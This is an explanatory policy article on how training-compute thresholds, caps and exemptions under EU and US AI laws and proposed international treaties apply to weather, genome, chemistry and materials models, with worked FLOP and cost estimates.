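# Separate compute thresholds and exemptions for scientific and domain-specific AI models

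## Training compute, thresholds and caps

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Regulators in the United States and the European Union have used it to identify models that deserve attention, partly because developers can estimate it before training starts. They had in mind general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which learn mostly from text and can do many unrelated tasks. But operations are counted the same way whatever the subject, so a compute rule can also cover domain-specific models, which are trained on data from a single field to do tasks in that field. For scientific models, lawmakers have to decide whether to apply the general limit, a stricter one, a looser one or none.

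Four kinds of scientific model matter most for that decision. Weather models learn from decades of atmospheric records and forecast wind, rain and temperature. Biological models learn from DNA, RNA or protein data, and predict protein shapes or propose new proteins. Chemistry models predict how molecules behave and suggest new molecules or ways to make them. Materials models do similar work for solids, such as finding crystals that might work in a battery.

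### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. FLOP is a count and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

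There are two ways to estimate a model's total. One starts from the model and its data. A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a language model takes in its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model computes a prediction. That makes 2 FLOP. The training software then computes a correction for every parameter, which costs about twice as much again, so 4 more. Hence the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models:

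training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP

If the developer runs through the same text twice, the tokens count twice.

This shortcut works best for standard language models. Epoch AI also calculated the compute layer by layer for the 2017 translation model that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut gives a higher figure, about 9.6 × 10^18, because it counts every parameter as if it were used in multiplication, while nearly a third of that model's parameters are in tables that the software only looks up.

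Other designs produce much larger errors. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion per token. With 33 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion by mistake would give more than 3 × 10^26, about thirty times too high. The shortcut can also give too low a figure for many image models and some weather models. These models slide one small filter across a whole grid, so each parameter is used many times per example, and an estimator has to add up the operations layer by layer.

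The other way to estimate the total starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Delays in memory and networks hold it to around 30–50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model rents 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second, and reaches 40% utilisation. The job takes about 19 days, or 1.64 million seconds:

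64 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (1.64 × 10^6) ≈ 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP

An outsider estimating training compute from hardware may have to guess the utilisation, the number format or even how long the chips ran, which is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it can. It gives its best-documented estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 3 in either direction, and its most speculative ones a factor of 31. Legal thresholds tend to be a factor of ten apart, so a threefold error is tolerable but a thirtyfold one is not. The developer has the logs and need not guess, so the uncertainty mainly affects anyone trying to check the developer's figure.

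There is also disagreement about which operations to count. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from the bulk of its data, and fine-tuning adapts the result afterwards. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute when they wrote and many different developers may fine-tune the same base model. A recital of the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler note an exception to their 1% figure in a footnote, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. Specialised scientific models built on another developer's base model could well also need more fine-tuning compute, relative to pre-training, than chatbots do.

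### From 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP

Chip rental prices can be used to estimate what these amounts of compute cost. SemiAnalysis, which tracks the chip market, listed the H100 at $2.82 an hour in March 2026. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a post on a chip rental company's site, puts most single-chip rates between $2 and $7 an hour. At 40% utilisation, 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 H100-hours, which cost about $20,000 at $3 an hour, and the cost rises in proportion to compute.

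The shortcut rule places DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash in the upper middle of the priced range. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, is above that range. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a hypothetical "Model A" from the European Commission's guidelines, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which is near the bottom of the range.

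| Training compute | Rough rental cost in 2026 | A model of about that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $20,000 | The 7-billion-parameter example above (4.2 × 10^22) |
| 10^23 FLOP | $200,000 | The Commission's Model A (7.5 × 10^22) |
| 10^24 FLOP | $2 million | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2.5 × 10^24) |
| 10^25 FLOP | $20 million | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10^24) |
| 10^26 FLOP | $200 million | Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26) |

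These costs cover the chips for one successful training run and exclude salaries, experiments and failed attempts. They are accurate only to within a factor of about three. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million in 2024, assuming a rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they considered optimistic.

Scientific models sit in the lower part of the table, as far as outsiders can tell. In mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and they generate language or video. It also searched for biology models of that size and found none. So for now, a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP does not affect scientific models, and special treatment matters mainly for thresholds of 10^24 and below. That could change quickly. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Epoch AI dates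 the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projected around 30 of them by the start of 2027.

### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty applies. The developer may still train the model but has to, for example, notify the government or test for dangerous capabilities. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless the provider can show otherwise.

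Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as an initial filter. More compute tends to mean fewer prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They conclude that because compute is such a crude measure, crossing a threshold should trigger light duties, such as notification and evaluation, and the evaluation results should determine what else the developer must do. More burdensome duties should have higher thresholds.

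A compute cap makes it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The institute has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. At the prices above, renting the chips for a 10^24 FLOP run costs about $2 million. The ban would cover a new model the size of V4-Flash.

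Misjudging what kind of model a developer is training does far more harm under a cap than under a threshold. If officials mistake a weather model for a general-purpose system under a threshold, the developer loses some staff time filing a notice and running evaluations that find nothing alarming, then continues. A cap would prevent the model from being trained at all, and the forecasts it would have improved would stay the same. The error would also be hard to discover, because there would be no finished model to test.

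Officials could also err the other way and let a general system through as a weather model. Under a threshold, they would miss a notification and some test results, which they could still demand later, but under a cap they would have allowed the training that the cap was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues think it essential to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, since afterwards governments would have to control every use of it as well. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but argue that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. Under a cap, officials therefore have to classify a system before training, when they have the least evidence about it.

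### The tool-only regime

Most discussion of exemptions from a cap rests on the idea of a tool-only regime, a set of rules that permits narrow AI tools and forbids more general or autonomous systems. The reasoning of Scher and colleagues is typical. They accept that AI used as a tool may cause mass unemployment, cyberattacks or new biological weapons, but think humanity would probably survive these. They do not expect it to survive systems that stop being passive tools and become capable enough to disempower people permanently, and they think nobody knows how to give such systems reliably human-friendly aims. They would therefore halt progress towards such systems, for decades if necessary. This reasoning does not apply to software that steers a car or predicts rain, and the proposal exempts "safe, narrow AI activities". The exemptions also have a practical motive, since a ban that spares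 useful products costs less and should be easier to agree on.

A compute cap is a single number, and no single number separates domain-specific tools from general systems. Training with 10^24 FLOP produces a weather model if the data are satellite and balloon measurements, and a capable chatbot if the data are text. Moving the cap does not help, because a small chatbot can take less compute to train than a large weather model, so any cap low enough to block the chatbot would also block the weather model. Compute is a fair guide to how capable a language model is compared with other language models, but it indicates almost nothing about how broad a model's abilities are.

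The European Commission has run into the same difficulty with a much milder rule, which determines which models count as general-purpose. Its guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission therefore added a second condition. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Classification still requires judgement, because a model that meets both conditions may fall outside the class if it lacks generality, and a smaller one may fall inside.

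### Three designs for a separate rule

Drafters can set a lower compute threshold for a scientific field they consider risky. The US order did this for biological sequences, setting the threshold at one-thousandth of the general one.

The drafter can instead set a higher cap for a field that looks benign. Developers of weather models, for example, might be allowed to train with up to 10^25 FLOP, while everyone else must stop at 10^24. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could do something similar by authorising runs above the cap, under oversight, for activities it deems safe.

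The drafter can instead remove the class from scope, so that the compute rule does not apply to it at any size. The Commission's guidelines have this effect for models that exceed 10^23 FLOP but are too narrow to be general-purpose. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist quoted by PPC Land, thought the passage on such models was probably the most important in the guidelines.

Higher ceilings and removal from scope are both exemptions, so developers will want their models to qualify for them. A company will want its model to count as a weather model if weather is exempt from a cap, but will want to avoid the biology category if biology has a lower threshold. The same definition may have to be robust to both incentives.

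Heim and Koessler add two conditions that any field-specific threshold should meet, whether it tightens or loosens the rules. First, more compute must mean more risk in that field. This is an empirical question, and it may not hold where data quality matters more than the size of the training run. Second, the threshold must not catch so many developers that nobody can oversee them. Training with 10^23 FLOP costs $200,000, so many university departments could afford to cross a threshold set at that level.

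## What AI laws in force do with scientific models

As of December 2026, the main AI laws of the European Union and the United States have no separate compute threshold for any science. They still treat scientific models differently from chatbots, mostly through their definitions. A duty that applies only to general-purpose models does not cover a weather model, however much compute was used to train it. It probably does not cover most genome models either, including any that could help someone design a virus, because these definitions depend on how broad a model is and not on how dangerous it might be within its field.

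### The European test for a general-purpose model

The EU AI Act gives companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market four main duties: to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act describes such a model as one with "significant generality" that can competently perform many distinct tasks, but it sets no measurable threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore provide the working test mentioned earlier, which requires more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text.

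The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. An earlier draft proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explains the increase in a footnote. Several models on its reference list were below 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and the Commission decided they were not typical of what the Act should cover. The higher threshold excludes many university projects without requiring a definition of a university.

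For scientific models, though, the condition about language matters more. The Commission reasons that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The Commission also includes image and video generators because they can produce many kinds of content on request.

The Commission's examples show how the two conditions work together. A model trained specifically on weather patterns or physical systems with 10^24 FLOP uses ten times the threshold compute, but it fails the second condition because it cannot generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission treats its narrow range of tasks as confirmation that it is outside the class. A chess program is also outside the class. A speech-transcription model also trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both conditions because it produces text,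 but it is still outside the class if transcription is all it does well.

The weather example sets no upper limit on training compute, so a forecasting model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be out of scope for the same reason as one trained with 10^24, as long as it remained narrow.

### Genome models under the same test

The Commission gives no example of a genome or protein model, so a developer has to argue by analogy. Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model on DNA. The model can predict which mutations are harmful and write new sequences.

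The model could arguably count as general-purpose. It writes strings of letters, which look like text. A recital of the Act, which the Commission quotes, also states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", should be considered to have significant generality. Self-supervision means learning from data without human labels, for example by predicting the next item in a sequence, and genome models can learn this way. The Act also does not require the "distinct tasks" to come from different fields, so predicting mutations and designing proteins might count as two.

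The case against including sequence models seems stronger. The Commission specifies that text includes computer code but does not mention biological sequences. Its reason for singling out language also does not apply to DNA, because nobody can hold a conversation or look up a fact in DNA. The Commission excludes weather models, even though a large one could also fit the recital's description, so a model that only reads and writes sequences is probably excluded too.

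A model that answers questions about genes in English sentences, however, generates language, so if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the test points towards general-purpose status. To avoid that status, its developer would have to show that it was as narrow as the transcription model. That could be difficult for a system built on an existing chatbot, because it could probably still write essays and computer programs.

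None of this is certain, because the guidelines are not binding. They set out how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission insists on assessing each case individually.

### Systemic risk and modified models

The provider of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold for presumed systemic risk, or of learning that the model will cross it, which can be before training ends. The provider's other duties include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft.

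The provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. A company with a very large language model for chemistry might try this using benchmark results, but it would bear the burden of proof. The argument may become easier to make over time, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time, not with a fixed level of ability. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of managing a risk that still exists.

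The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It cannot use this power on a genome model that is too narrow to count as general-purpose, even if tests show that the model can design a working pathogen.

Many scientific teams adapt another developer's general-purpose model instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, the team normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For example, a laboratory might take DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and train it further on protein data:

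2.5 × 10^24 ÷ 3 ≈ 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP

At the prices in the previous section, that much compute costs about $1.7 million, so few laboratories would reach it. Those that did would have to document only their own changes and added data.

The amount can be far smaller if the laboratory neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it, because it must then use a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model without systemic risk, that is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs around $67,000. Whether a modification makes the laboratory a new provider can therefore depend on how much the original developer had published. For a model with systemic risk, the amount is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a laboratory that exceeds it also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

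The rule applies when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. If the original developer continues training it, the Commission treats the result as the same model.

### The research exclusions

Two paragraphs of Article 2 exempt research from the Act. Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes an AI system or model and its output if its makers built it and put it into use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion can last for the model's whole life. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity only until the system or model goes on the market or into service. It covers product development by companies as well as academic work, according to AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25*.

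The word "sole" causes most of the difficulty in Article 2(6). A genome model that a university builds and uses only for its own experiments qualifies. A model that a weather service runs every morning to issue public forecasts probably does not, even if scientists built it, because forecasting for the public is a service. Any case for excluding that model has to rest on its narrow scope instead. A general chatbot does not qualify just because a chemist uses it. According to the rest of the recital, also on AI Act Explorer, any other AI system that may be used in research remains subject to the Act.

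The exclusion has no compute limit or risk test. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses would be outside the Act at any size if research were its only purpose. Other EU law and ethical standards would still apply to the work.

Publishing a model makes its status harder to judge, because once anyone can download the parameters, the laboratory can no longer be sure that the model is used only for research. A research-only licence would support the laboratory's claim to the exclusion. If that claim fails and the model counts as general-purpose, however, the same licence would rule out the Act's open-source exemption, which relieves models without systemic risk of some documentation duties. The European Commission does not accept research-only licences as open source, though the guidelines do allow narrower safety terms if they are proportionate and do not single out particular groups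 of users.

### The amendments of 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. The provisions on general-purpose models continue to apply as planned, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published three days after the amendments took effect, still gives 10^23 FLOP as the current figure and lists no changes to the research exclusions among the main ones. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

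The Omnibus mainly delays a different set of rules, those for high-risk uses of AI. These depend on what a system does, regardless of its training compute. A weather model outside the general-purpose class could still come under them if, for example, an electricity company made it part of a system that controls the grid. The rules for uses in critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027.

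### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. A weather model doesn't meet this definition, whatever its size. A genome model probably doesn't either, but if its developer advertises it as a foundation model for biology, a regulator could cite that as evidence that it does.

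SB 53 has no lower compute threshold for biology models. It addresses biological weapons by requiring large developers of general models to assess whether their systems could help someone make one. It also has no special exemption for universities, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered any AI model above that threshold, general or not, if the compute cost more than $100 million, so a genome model that large would have been included. That version exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. Amendments in 2026 brought the definitions close to California's, which emphasize general models. The treatment of universities matters little at this threshold, since renting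 the chips for a 10^26 run costs about $200 million.

Illinois's SB 315 is another state measure on frontier AI. Whether it covers very large scientific models again depends on how it defines a covered model. A definition based on compute would include them unless it also required a model to be general-purpose.

### A federal definition based on hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order singles out models by their cyber capabilities rather than by compute or scientific field. It tells agencies to develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model qualifies.

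Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered and, if it is, can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define which models are covered, and gave agencies until 1 August to do so. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow.

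Under this approach, officials test what a model can do, so they do not have to classify it by field or decide whether a system trained on both papers and protein sequences is a biology model. A small model that is very good at breaking into computers can be covered while a huge weather model is not. However, developers cannot tell from a published number whether their models are covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government may be able to widen or narrow its review without public notice.

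The order leaves a gap in biology because it does not cover a genome model that has no hacking ability, regardless of what the model can do with a virus. A similar definition for biological capabilities is possible in principle, but the tests would be harder to run. Officials can score an attempted break-in on a computer, but confirming that a newly designed virus works would require a laboratory and would itself be dangerous.

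### The biology bills in Congress

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed three bills in Congress on AI and biological weapons: the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act. It also supports a provision of a fourth, the Frontier Act, that would require leading AI companies to admit independent evaluators, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*.

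Neither that report nor the Spanish agency EFE's account in Infobae's *OpenAI respalda proyectos de ley en EEUU sobre IA* (2026) mentions a compute threshold for biological models in any of these bills. The titles of the first three suggest a different approach. Two are about biological data, and EFE describes the Scale Biology Act as a measure on standards and calibration in engineering biology. Such standards could make biological data easier to use for training, or easier to control, but they would not by themselves require anyone to report a training run.

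Lawmakers can regulate data separately from models. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, separately discusses the biological risks of general-purpose models, the governance of biological data and the governance of biological AI tools. A law on data could cover a dangerous genome model that is too narrow for the EU's definition and too small for California's, because the law would apply before training, regardless of the size of the training run.

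The table shows how the current rules apply to a weather model and to a genome model that produces only biological sequences. For New York, it uses the rule that takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Number | Weather model | Genome model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose duties | 10^23 FLOP, plus language output, or images or video from text | Outside if narrow; the Commission gives this example | Probably outside; no official example |
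| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | 10^25 FLOP, for general-purpose models only | Outside if narrow | Outside unless it counts as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(6) exclusion | None | Excluded if solely for research; daily public forecasting probably does not qualify | Excluded if solely for research |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, for foundation models only | Outside | Probably outside |
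| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Outside if the model lacks generality | Probably outside |
| US Executive Order 14409 | None; classified cyber tests | Outside without advanced cyber capabilities | Outside without advanced cyber capabilities, whatever its biological ones |

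## Choosing between a stricter line, a looser line and no exemption

The laws above exclude most scientific models as a side effect of defining general-purpose ones. Someone drafting a new compute rule can choose deliberately for each field by asking four questions. Does more training compute bring more risk in this field? How many developers would the rule catch? What benefit would a cap prevent? How close are the field's models to general ability? The first two are Heim and Koessler's conditions for any field-specific threshold. The other two matter mainly for caps.

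### Whether more compute brings more risk

Heim and Koessler would first check whether scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction errors, hold in the field. To link compute to risk, the drafter also needs to know whether a more accurate model in that field is more dangerous. Weather models, for example, may well forecast better when developers use more compute, but a better forecast is of little use as a weapon.

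If a model's ability depends mainly on compute, a compute threshold can work, and a stricter one is worth considering where models much smaller than chatbots could do serious harm. If ability depends mainly on something else, such as the quality of the data, a compute threshold will sort models badly wherever the drafter sets it. Heim and Koessler suspect that this is true of specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. They are also unsure about larger sequence models, because few researchers have measured scaling in them. Their doubts count against a compute threshold for biology but do not show that biology models are safe. A drafter worried about those models could regulate the data or test what the models can do.

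The right threshold will also change over time. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. Heim and Koessler note that the same improvements are also a reason to raise it, because they let small companies and universities train models that used to be out of their reach. They think officials should re-examine a threshold at least every couple of months. A general threshold of 10^26 FLOP could be lowered a long way before it affected universities, but a field threshold of 10^23 FLOP has very little room to fall because many university departments can already use that much compute.

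### How many developers the rule would catch

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says compute thresholds are attractive partly because they can spare small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers. A low threshold for a single scientific field loses much of that advantage. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them also covers many laboratories.

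The number of models a regulator can oversee depends on the duty that the threshold triggers. A regulator could probably handle several thousand short notices a year. But if an official had to approve each training run in person, and 500 laboratories each trained four models a year above the threshold, officials would have to make 2,000 visits a year, mostly to check on harmless work.

Falling chip prices enlarge the group even without scientific progress, because more people can afford to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. The lower prices do not make such a model any more dangerous. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators who raise a threshold to keep their workload manageable are accepting more risk.

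### What a cap would prevent

Under a cap, society loses the difference in value between the best model that developers can train within it and the best they could train without it, not the total value of weather forecasting or drug discovery. If the largest models in a field use a hundredth of the permitted compute, that difference is currently zero and an exemption can wait. If they are close to the cap, the drafter needs to find out how much a tenfold increase in compute would improve them, and whether users would notice.

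Models can also improve under a fixed compute limit, since better data and algorithms would continue to advance AI, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Scientific fields could do comparatively well, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose systems but permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

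How long the cap lasts also matters. A field can probably tolerate two years of slower progress, but even small annual losses add up to a large one over the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

### How close the models are to general ability

A cap of this kind is meant to prevent general systems, so an exemption is safest for models that are entirely specialized. A model trained from scratch on atmospheric measurements that produces only maps of wind and rain is about as far from a general system as a large model can be. An exemption is riskier if the training data include ordinary text, if the developer starts from an existing chatbot, or if the finished system can plan and carry out a series of steps by itself.

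A large benefit does not qualify a general system for an exemption. Even one that is excellent at chemistry is the kind of system the cap is meant to limit.

| What the drafter finds | Design that fits |
|---|---|
| Serious harm is possible below the general threshold, more compute makes it more likely, and few developers are involved | A stricter threshold |
| Serious harm is possible, but compute is a poor guide to it | Rules on data or tests of capabilities, with no separate compute threshold |
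| Little harm is likely, the models are narrow, and they are near the cap | A higher cap, or removal from scope |
| Little harm is likely, the models are narrow, and they are far below the cap | No exemption yet, with a date for review |
| The models are close to general ability | No exemption |

A field can belong in two rows. For example, a drafter might require reports on protein models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP because someone could misuse them, and also let developers train them with up to 10^25 FLOP, ten times the general cap, because these models are far from general-purpose. The two rules are compatible because the reporting threshold addresses misuse and the cap addresses loss of control.

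### Narrow systems in proposals for caps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs in a 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that if he had complete freedom to write the law, he might make "a single exception" for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet, or to the point where it starts talking or planning. He would drop the exception immediately if it complicated matters at all.

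Inspectors could check a model's purpose and data before training, but they could not tell whether it had begun to plan until training was under way or finished. Yudkowsky chose biology, yet later the same year the US executive order singled out biological-sequence models for stricter treatment. He was worried about AI escaping human control, which a model trained only on proteins is unlikely to do. The order was also concerned that people might use such a model to make a weapon.

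*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) makes no exception for narrow systems. The draft treaty would prohibit AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. It defines AI as any artificial system that learns from data and improves, which covers weather and genome models. Its article on national regulation lets states add rules based on the domain in which a system operates, but the ban still applies. The lower threshold would probably cause more trouble for science than the cap. At the prices used earlier, 10^21 FLOP costs about $2,000, which a graduate student could pay from a modest research grant. Above that level, a developer would have to show that it follows the applicable safeguards, which might include outside audits and risk assessments.

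*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, focuses on what AI systems can do. One of its safety conditions, according to the blogger starship006 (2024), is to keep AI from reaching superhuman level at general tasks. A model that predicts crystal structures meets that condition however good its predictions get. But the condition refers to the abilities of a finished system, so officials would still need a way to apply it before training.

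The physicist Anthony Aguirre sets his cap much higher. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard limits of 10^27 FLOP on the compute behind any model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs. It doesn't exempt narrow systems, which hardly need an exemption at present because a training run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $2 billion and use about twice the compute of Grok 4. Aguirre's proposed liability rules do treat narrow systems more leniently. Developers of systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality would be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had taken proper care. Developers who could show that their system was narrow would face ordinary liability, which depends on fault, and, later, lighter regulation. Aguirre avoids the classification problem at the cap only by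 setting it so high that Scher and colleagues, whose limit is a thousand times lower, would consider it far too permissive.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most developed exemption clause of the group. Under its fourth article, US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing any run in the supervised range, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. (This contradicts the article's notes, which describe these runs as needing a report but no approval.) Paragraph 4 lets the treaty's technical body authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exemption can allow runs above the cap under oversight, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve runs in the supervised range.

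Weather, chemistry and materials are not on that list, so their developers would have to persuade the director-general. The draft supports climate and materials research in a different article, but that article lifts only the ban on research, so a climate scientist could invent a better model design and still be forbidden to train it at full size. If a developer went ahead without authorisation, the draft would presume that they were trying to build superintelligence, as it does for anyone who breaks the training limits.

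Two other provisions could unexpectedly restrict scientific teams. The draft treats any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training and bans it above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the main cap. A laboratory that adapts an existing protein model can therefore use much less compute than one that trains a new model, and paragraph 4 does not make clear whether an exemption can raise the 10^23 FLOP limit. Runs in the supervised range may also use only techniques on an approved list, so a presumption of approval would do little to help a weather modeller whose method is not listed.

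An earlier version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, requires a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council for each exemption. In the November 2025 draft, the technical body can grant an exemption unless a council member vetoes it, so an exemption can pass without any action by the council. However, a single member can also block an exemption that every other member supports. With only the United States and China on the council, as the November draft initially provides, either country could block an exemption under both rules. If the council grew to nine members, six votes would carry an exemption under the earlier rule, even if one of the two powers objected.

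The later version is stricter, however, for ordinary runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Under the earlier version, 30 days without a response counts as approval, although officials can extend the period as often as they like. The later version requires inspectors from both countries to sign. Scientific developers in that range would have more reason to seek an exemption under the later version, because ordinary approval would be slower and less certain.

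### Arguments for exempting science

The best-known argument comes from the investor Ben Horowitz. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing at 10^26 operations, and Horowitz asked on a podcast, "What if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" (quoted in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, 2024). In the same story, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, defends the threshold as a way to spare models known to be unable to cause critical harm. Aguirre accepts that such thresholds are imprecise but calls that a poor argument for doing nothing.

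Neither reply deals with the cancer model. Under SB 1047, the developer could have trained it but would have had to test it, which seems reasonable for such a powerful system. Horowitz's question is much harder to answer under a cap, where the answer depends on what kind of model would find the cure. If a narrow biological model could do it, an exemption solves the problem and the cap can stay. If it takes a general system, an exemption for science wouldn't help, and governments would have to decide whether the hope of a cure justifies the risk that led them to adopt the cap. Horowitz offers no evidence either way. No known biology model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so probably nobody yet knows what a narrow one of that size could do.

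In *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), staff at the Institute for Law & AI, advise lawmakers to pair compute thresholds with exemptions and lighter tiers of duties. They argue that debates about AI policy too often get stuck on whether a threshold is too burdensome for one group, when changing the number is often not the best way to help that group. The same reasoning applies to a cap. If weather agencies can get relief only by raising the cap for everyone, they will argue for that, and a higher cap would also allow larger chatbots. An exemption would meet the agencies' needs without changing the general limit.

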